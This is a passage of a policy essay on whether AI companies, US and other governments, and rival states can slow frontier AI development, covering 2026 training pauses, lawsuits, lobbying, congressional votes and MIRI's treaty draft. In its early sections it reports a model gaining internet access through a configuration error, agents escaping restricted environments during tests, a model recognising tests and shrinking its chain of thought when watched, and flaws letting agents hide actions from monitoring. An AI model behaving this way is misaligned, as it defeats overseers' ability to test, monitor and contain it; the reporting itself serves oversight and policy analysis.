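The companies' conduct in the second half of 2026 was more encouraging than these documents. In July senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. In August OpenAI found that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a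 few weeks to improve security and run more tests.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, calling for the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day.

OpenAI paused training again later that month, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

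On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident prompted the decision. He will extend the delay if progress by January does not satisfy him. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time.

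Anthropic is also trying out a shorter restraint. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, though it may still use it for safety research.

OpenAI responded within hours of Amodei's second essay. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans AI systems may become, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each limit. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

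### What testers could tell about GPT-6 Astra

The August pause ended when OpenAI released Astra. According to Rodriguez, the testers had told the company that they could not determine whether the model was safe, for two reasons. About half the time, Astra detected that it was in a test, so it might have behaved well only for that reason. It also wrote much less in its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, when testers told it that someone was reading the log.

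Tests like these can still show what a model can do, such as break into a system. They are much weaker evidence of how it would behave when it thinks nobody is checking. Testers could try to rely on the half of the tests that Astra didn't recognise, but they would need to know which ones those were. If they identify them by reading the chain of thought, a shorter log makes the result less reliable.

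A company that can't judge a model's intentions can still try to contain the model by restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. But METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

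Releasing Astra despite the testers' doubts would not necessarily have broken OpenAI's framework, which allows the company's leadership to accept remaining risks. That is a serious weakness in a promise made under competition. Even if the threshold is clear and the company does all the required tests, when the results are ambiguous, the people with the strongest commercial reasons to go ahead make the decision.

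### Why the executives don't simply agree

In April 2026, before any of these pauses, Grace asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what was stopping the heads of the AI companies from agreeing to pause. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity, yet all seem unable to resist the race. They are also rich, powerful and very good at getting things done, and one of them was on a world champion team at the board game Diplomacy. If they decided together to pause, Grace thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the deal. She accepts that China's leader is one of those people, but asks whether anyone has seriously tried to persuade him.

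One possible answer is that others can take away much of their power. Hassabis works for Alphabet, and Amodei has answered to public shareholders since Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, which raised $81 billion. Investors who are paying for rapid progress might replace an executive who stopped it. This explains reluctance to stop alone better than reluctance to stop together, because in a joint pause no company would lose ground to the others and all could keep selling their existing models.

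The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day Amodei announced the delay is weaker evidence than it seems that investors don't mind caution. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, and the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, as the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

The executives may also disagree with Grace about their own projects. Someone who calls AI extremely dangerous can still believe that his own company would handle it safely and that a rival would not. Amodei writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Under the illustrative values used earlier for two countries, a player who puts the risk from its own project below 37% would rather race alone than join a mutual pause. An executive with similar values could sincerely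 warn the public about a 20% risk and still not want a mutual pause.

Anthropic also stays in the race because it hopes to start what it calls a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and other companies adopt them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and says those companies then become much more interested in copying those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the tactic but thinks the overall strategy is not worth it, because it also encourages rivals to race to superintelligence and he considers even the best of Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

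Distrust is harder to dismiss, because the pauses of 2026 show how little companies can see of each other. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October. A rival that had paused in response and waited for the announcement before resuming would have lost an extra 22 days. Outsiders never saw the original November date for Anthropic's training run, and they won't see when the run begins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that cannot restart once they stop, such delays in news can keep both racing until disaster. Evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay if they were allowed to tell rivals what they see.

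Antitrust law may be another obstacle, since it forbids competitors from making certain agreements that harm customers. Six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of what subscribers pay for. Much of their case rests on Amodei's essay and the public replies to it. They object to what they call "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself. If they are right, the law lets a company pause only by itself, even though competition makes that harder to accept than a joint pause.

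A court may reject the plaintiffs' claims, but a lawsuit can discourage companies from talking even if it fails. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the US government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. By November, lawyers were publishing advice such as Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026).

The antitrust problem would not stop the executives from asking for a law together. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. By 30 November the companies were more or less doing this, and had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but they were asking for different things. Amodei wants waiting periods and government power to block models, Altman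 and Brockman want limits on how intelligent AI may become, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, suspects Amodei of wanting rules that only large companies can afford. A company risks little by asking for regulation until a particular rule is about to pass, so these statements are weaker evidence of restraint than the pauses.

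### What the pauses cost

If a company pauses without another strong reason to stop, and loses ground by pausing, that is good evidence that it will put safety ahead of competition. OpenAI had a strong business reason for its September pause, because its models were getting onto the internet and it needed to repair its security. That pause lasted 11 days, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after it began. The August pause was longer and followed a discovery about what Astra could do. It was expensive, as Rodriguez says, but OpenAI then released the model without an answer to the testers' main question.

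Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because no incident forced it. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the delay less weight, because Anthropic decides when it ends and kept releasing new products, including two more models ten days before its shares began trading. It does accept that the company moved the date, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

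The same post mentions the case in which an AI company may have given up the most by restraining itself. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, and delaying a release does not stop a company from using the model internally or training the next one.

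Six weeks, about a ninth of a year, is also short next to the one or two extra years that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. It doesn't cancel out the recent acceleration either. If a company works twice as fast as it did a year ago and stops completely for six weeks, it still does in one year what would have taken 92 weeks at the old pace.

Future pauses will probably set companies back further. When people do most of the research, a company that stops for a month falls about a month behind. Rodriguez argues that if a rival's AI systems could do all of the research, the rival might make several months' progress in that time and keep speeding up. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day that one of its human researchers works. Companies that accepted a pause in 2026 may refuse one a year or two later, when the models are more dangerous.

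The second premise is therefore too strong as worded. Companies have slowed down alone, and Anthropic did so without an emergency. But none of their training pauses has yet lasted longer than the few months that separate the leading companies. If Anthropic is still unsatisfied in January and keeps waiting while a rival overtakes it, which its own policy would not require, that would be much stronger evidence against the pessimists.

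## Whether national governments will act in time

A law would bind every AI company in a country, so none of them would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying it. Pessimists still expect governments to do too little or act too late, because legislation is slow, leaders may not want to impose the costs, and the industry can lobby against it. Some also hold a more general theory about why societies leave serious problems unsolved.

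### Civilizational inadequacy

Yudkowsky set out this theory in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He uses "civilizational inadequacy" to mean that whole societies fail at important tasks, even when a solution exists and many people know about it. One of his examples is a soybean-oil intravenous formula that American hospitals gave to babies who could not digest food. It damaged their livers, and some died. Doctors in Europe could use a safer formula based on fish oil, but for years the US regulator did not approve it.

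Yudkowsky thinks one common cause of such failures is that the people who make a decision gain little by making it well. A senator who helped pass a law to slow AI down would anger investors and donors immediately, and nobody would see any disaster the law prevented. President Trump has similar incentives. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he sees the AI industry as an engine for the American stock market.

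Failures also happen when necessary information doesn't reach the people who decide. AI companies know far more about their models than Congress does. Wiblin lists questions the companies have not answered publicly, such as which models they are training now and whether they have withheld any safety test results because they were so bad. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares describe a related problem in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many policymakers they meet in Washington think the engineers have AI under control, while people in the industry often say that regulation will fix the problem.

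Finally, a system can fail in several places at once, so that no single actor can fix it. American AI law may be stuck in this way. Supporters of strict state laws fear that a federal law would replace them with something weaker, and companies have less reason to accept a federal law that leaves the state laws in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the Democratic representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most capable models, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Some incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

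The theory fits these facts well, but it may fit too easily, because an observer can find bad incentives, missing information or poor coordination after almost any government failure. These problems are also present when governments do act. California, the home of most of the leading AI companies, passed a safety law for frontier AI in 2025. The Trump administration, which opposes binding rules, forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026. Someone who relied on Yudkowsky's theory would probably have bet against both. To predict such cases, the theory would have to specify how bad the incentives must be to prevent action.

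It also makes honest disagreement easy to overlook. A senator may have good incentives and all the relevant facts, and still vote against a bill because she thinks it would do harm.

### Six doublings in two years

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Length means the time a skilled person would need, and the model has to succeed half the time. Several estimates from 2026 suggest that this length doubles about every four months. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law and bring it into force, there is time for six doublings, and

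2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64.

If AI models could do eight-hour tasks when a legislator introduced the bill, they could do 512-hour tasks, about three months of full-time work, by the time it took effect. This 64-fold increase depends heavily on how quickly task length doubles. If it doubled every seven months, as METR estimated in early 2025, the increase would be about 11-fold.

Two years is a realistic figure. Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, almost 23 months after Wiener introduced the first bill. The European Union took more than five years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added these during the negotiations,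 and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

A model that can do tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous. METR's tasks come mostly from software and research and have clearer criteria for success than most real work. Task length also doesn't show whether a model is misaligned or how well its developers can contain it. Some dangerous tasks are short. An expert might need only an afternoon to find a serious flaw in a piece of software, so a model could become dangerous long before it could do three months of work.

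Even a slow legislature can keep the law from becoming outdated by leaving urgent decisions to an agency. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in June 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That same month, the Commerce Department took similar action against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models without a new law. Mythos later returned in a limited form with more safeguards, as Scribner reports in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

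Speed is therefore mainly an obstacle to passing the first law. But Congress may have less than two years to pass that law. Wiblin cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027.

### What governments have done

In early December 2026, no US federal law set mandatory safety rules for frontier AI companies, though members of Congress had tried to write one. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the Congress that ends in January, about half of them aimed at reducing harms.

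The government mostly relies on voluntary arrangements. Under one, companies can give it up to 30 days of early access to new models. Another is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it, and a board committee oversees everything.

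Outside auditors and board committees could catch problems that a company's managers would rather ignore, but the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories left open the possibility of making these measures law later.

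Some states have gone further. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from developers that don't comply. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. These laws make some of the companies' voluntary promises enforceable. However, each company still writes its own framework and can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February. California can then enforce only the new version.

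More state laws will probably follow. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. Wiblin wants California to take big steps immediately as a stopgap. A strict law in California alone could affect most frontier AI development in the United States, unless companies moved their work elsewhere or Congress overrode it.

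On paper, the European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the risk of losing control of a model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, order a company to reduce a risk, take a model off the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But keeping a model out of Europe does not stop an American company from training it in the United States and using it only internally.

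The EU also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by a year or more. This shows that European governments will delay rules when industry finds them burdensome. The delay is weaker evidence about how they will respond to takeover risk, because the postponed duties mostly concern ordinary products, and the EU left the safety duties for general-purpose models in place.

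The British government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by September 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies.

### Lobbying and election money

POGO calculates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings total $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, as Gold reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

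The industry spent far more on the midterm elections, but it did not all spend on the same side. Leading the Future, a political funding network backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results from shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided:

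| Network | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim is inconsistent with these figures, at least for the two networks. However, the investors behind Leading the Future also gave a great deal elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the contributions of Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, most of it to Republicans.

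Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its power, because it gave mostly to candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Leading the Future's spending may have helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, who lost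 in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

The spending also angered people. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million because so many OpenAI employees objected. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Opponents of a bill can also block it without winning elections. It has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so they need to stop it at only one of these stages. They can also lobby the president directly. Lau and colleagues report that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. This followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Congress may still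 reverse the policy, since the House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

### The case against binding rules

Many opponents of regulation make arguments that deserve an answer, no matter who pays to promote them. The most common is that rules would slow American companies and let China catch up. This is a serious objection to making companies wait a long time before they use a new model. It is a much weaker objection to incident reporting, which takes little time, and it is a reason to require companies to protect their models from theft. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American companies.

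Leading the Future's main complaint is that companies would have to follow many different state laws. That is a reason to have one national law, but it doesn't determine how strict that law should be.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Supporters of such bills can reply that new dangers usually appear first in the largest models. But cheaper models tend to catch up, so a fixed threshold will miss more of the danger over time.

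Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to develop like other technologies, would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening its defences against cyberattacks, than impose strict controls. They worry that such controls would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, which would create new dangers. Resilience would help whether or not they are right about AI, though it would help less against a takeover by systems better than people at finding weaknesses, a possibility they consider unlikely.

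### What voters want

Most Americans want more caution on AI. In a September poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% said AI was developing too fast. Wiblin cites another in which 67% said it was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. In a midterm exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

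It is less clear that voters will punish politicians who ignore AI safety. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, and people can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without worrying about superintelligence. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Wiblin himself puts AI fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash against Republicans.

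Congress has responded most readily to these local concerns. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres. That is more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the bill has nothing to do with controlling advanced AI. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* mentions living costs, health care and investigations of the Trump administration in its account of the Democrats' plans for their first 100 days, but not AI.

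There are signs of broader interest in Congress. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Wiener will enter the House in January, as will Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she is more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year ago.

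### Votes in the new Congress

Several races were still undecided when Wiblin made his count. Commander (2026) reports in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* that the Democrats had 260 House seats by 3 December, ten more than Wiblin's minimum. The Associated Press projected the last of these after a recount in Minnesota, where officials expected to certify the result on 8 December. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* confirms Wiblin's Senate figure and says that Republicans are favoured in the two Louisiana House runoffs on 12 December.

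If Republicans win both runoffs, the numbers for overriding a veto are:

| Chamber | Democratic seats | Votes to override | Republicans needed | Share of all Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 260 | 290 | 30 | 17% |
| Senate | 56 | 67 | 11 | 25% |

If Democrats win both chambers, they will need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. The table assumes that every Democrat votes to override and that nobody is absent. (Absences lower the number, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the members voting.) The Senate is harder, because one in four Republicans there would have to vote against a president of their own party. A filibuster, the Senate's usual way of blocking bills, takes 60 votes to end, so Democrats would need only four Republicans. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get those four votes.

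The bills under discussion range from emergency powers to an outright ban:

| Bill | Main measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency power to suspend a model | Trahan is rewriting it and adding disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps build new AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut their systems down, and the government can order it after certain catastrophes | Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for it |
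| Human Control Over AI Act | No models capable of improving themselves until safeguards are in place | Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to introduce it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January |

Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so even the existing ones have to start again. According to the Associated Press, lawmakers have not agreed on the main ideas for a law or on whether it should override state rules.

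Trump might sign a law he likes. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports that after the election he said, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us", but added that he was open to good ideas. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March. That framework covers child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, so a law confined to it would do almost nothing about AI takeover. A law based on the September accord would be more useful because it could require outside audits, though it would not slow development.

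Congress can also attach measures to bills that a president finds hard to veto. It overrode only one of Trump's first-term vetoes, to pass the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests using such a bill to fund CAISI, the agency he thinks would probably enforce any federal AI rules. Committees can hold hearings without the president's consent and make company staff answer questions under oath, which would give Congress some of the information it lacks. Senators can also delay nominees for important AI posts.

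Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better security against theft therefore have a reasonable chance of becoming law by the end of 2028. A compulsory slowdown is unlikely by then unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans break with him. The next president takes office in January 2029, a little over two years after the midterms. At the 2026 pace, that is enough time for another six doublings.

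## Whether rival states can agree on limits and check them

A law in one country does not bind its rivals. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The researchers therefore want an agreement that covers every country, and in November 2025 they published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft sets out in detail what rival states would have to accept, so it is a useful test of the fourth premise.

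### What the MIRI draft asks for

The United States and China would lead a council that other powerful states could join later. Members would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

The main limit is on the size of a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs). Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low enough that it would have banned the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI's researchers chose a cautious figure because nobody knows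 how much computing it takes to make a dangerous model.

The chip rule would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the ceiling but about a week to reach the lower threshold. The rule would therefore enforce the ceiling fairly well, but governments would need other ways to catch unapproved runs below it.

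The draft also bans research into better training methods, since these let people build stronger models with the same chips. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would check that the permitted training runs used only approved methods.

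Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

MIRI's researchers admit their plan has serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

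### What inspectors could check

Aaron Scher, one of the draft's writers, had already studied verification with Lisa Thiergart. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), they assume that the cheating state is rich and capable, and examine how the other side could catch it.

Inspectors would begin by tracking the chips rather than searching for hidden data centres, which may be hard to detect. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so new ones are relatively easy to track from the factory. To find chips already sold, governments would have to combine company reports, supply-chain records, intelligence and data on electricity use. Inspectors would then visit each site, count the chips and install cameras, all with existing technology.

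They would also need to know what the chips were doing. Heavy electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but it does not reliably show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Operators could log every chip's work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the logged jobs on computers that both sides trust. Another method would restrict the connections between chips. A group of 128 could have fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside, enough to send text to users but not to take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and inspectors would not have to see any code.

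Finally, the operator would have to show that any unaccounted-for chip-hours were too few to train a forbidden model. This is difficult because several sites with a few thousand chips each might train one together.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, if they wanted to enough. Most of the verification methods they describe still need years of development, but physical access can often replace the missing technology. A government that wanted an agreement next year would therefore have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

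Some things would be hard to check even then:

- **Algorithmic research.** Researchers need chips for experiments, but they can do much of the work without a large site that anyone could find.
- **Secret state projects.** Inspectors can count the chips a government declares. They cannot easily prove that it has declared all of them.
- **Deletion of a trained model.** A model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy in seconds. An inspector who watches an engineer delete it learns nothing about other copies.

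Strong security could keep a model from leaving its data centre, but only if it is in place before anyone makes a copy. A training run is hard to undo, which is one reason the MIRI draft calls for stopping before a dangerous model exists. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

### Catching up with a fraction of the chips

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about controlling chips and much less so about controlling algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose the leading project pauses and a secret one carries on with a small share of its compute. If both start with equally good algorithms, the secret project catches up after

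halving time × log₂(1 / share of compute).

| Secret project's share of compute | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

Carlsmith gives the figures for eight months, and the others follow from his range. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would be working on them, with fewer chips, though AI systems that do research could speed up the improvement. Coalition members could also tighten the limits on compute as algorithms improved. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world.

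The difficulty therefore depends on how long the pause has to last. Almost every case in the table would allow for Amodei's one or two extra years, but none would allow for MIRI's decades. A much longer pause would require governments to find nearly every secret research project, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed for that would itself be very frightening.

### Approving the next model

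Carlsmith's other barrier appears when someone wants to resume development. Within one country, a company can show a regulator its evidence that the next model will be safe. The evidence may contain trade secrets, but the regulator can employ neutral staff and punish leaks. Rival states have no obviously neutral party to review such evidence. If the United States had to explain its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, it would assume that China would soon have them. Any secret Chinese project could then use those methods, which would shorten the time a pause could last.

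The countries could share all their methods openly, but the leader would lose its advantage, and its security agencies would probably object. AI systems might one day check a rival's evidence without revealing it. Governments could also forbid everything at first and work out approvals later, which is close to the MIRI draft. The draft suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment research has a record of success over many years and the world has a jointly monitored project. Carlsmith thinks this kind of plan is less likely to win support, because governments want to know how they will eventually get the benefits.

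### Why theft could defeat a slowdown

A rival can steal better algorithms instead of developing its own. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading companies is too weak for a safe delay. He thinks that if a company decided not to deploy a very powerful model because it saw signs of misalignment, there is a good chance that the model, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen during the delay. The company would then have to choose between continuing with a model it didn't trust and watching someone else continue with a copy.

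He proposes that the companies stop improving algorithms now and resume only when they can protect both their models and their research secrets. If they wait until AI systems are doing most of the research, China could steal a superintelligence partway through, and slowing down would no longer help. A company or the US government could follow this advice without China's agreement.

However, the secrecy that protects a slowdown also makes it harder to prove to a rival that the slowdown is real. An agreement would need security that stops theft but still lets inspectors do their work. Several of Scher and Thiergart's methods, such as the restricted connections between chips, are meant to do both.

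### Koonin's objections

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks a global agreement to restrain AI development would fail for three reasons.

One obstacle is verification. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and radioactive traces, but from the outside, a data centre training an AI model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Koonin says a determined person needs only a credit card and a cloud account to train a model. That is true of small models but exaggerated for frontier models, which require thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. As algorithms improve, though, it will become true of increasingly dangerous models.

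He also thinks states keep agreements only when it requires little sacrifice. Climate treaties have fallen far short of their goals, and AI offers military power as well as wealth. He argues that authoritarian states could cheat in secret while democracies complied in public.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of objection in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that a government that understood superintelligence would have no reason to cheat, because it would be killing itself. Climate change is different, because a country that keeps polluting gets the whole benefit and suffers only part of the harm. But their argument depends on what governments believe, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In that case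 they would rely on the other great powers to threaten force, and to use it if necessary. That might restrain a small country, but using force against the United States or China could start a nuclear war.

The MIRI draft partly addresses Koonin's point about authoritarian states by giving each side's inspectors physical access to the other's chips. Banned research would still be harder to hide in an open society than in a closed one.

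Koonin's last objection is that doctors, farmers, teachers and software developers all benefit from better models, and he doubts that any government could withhold those models for long. MIRI would let people keep today's models and build narrow new ones, though Carlsmith suspects that narrow systems will deliver less than their advocates hope. Koonin adds that the American backlash is about how people use AI, not about its development. Most Americans in polls said AI was developing too fast, which is evidence against this claim, but they had not yet been asked to give up a benefit such as a new cancer treatment for a pause.

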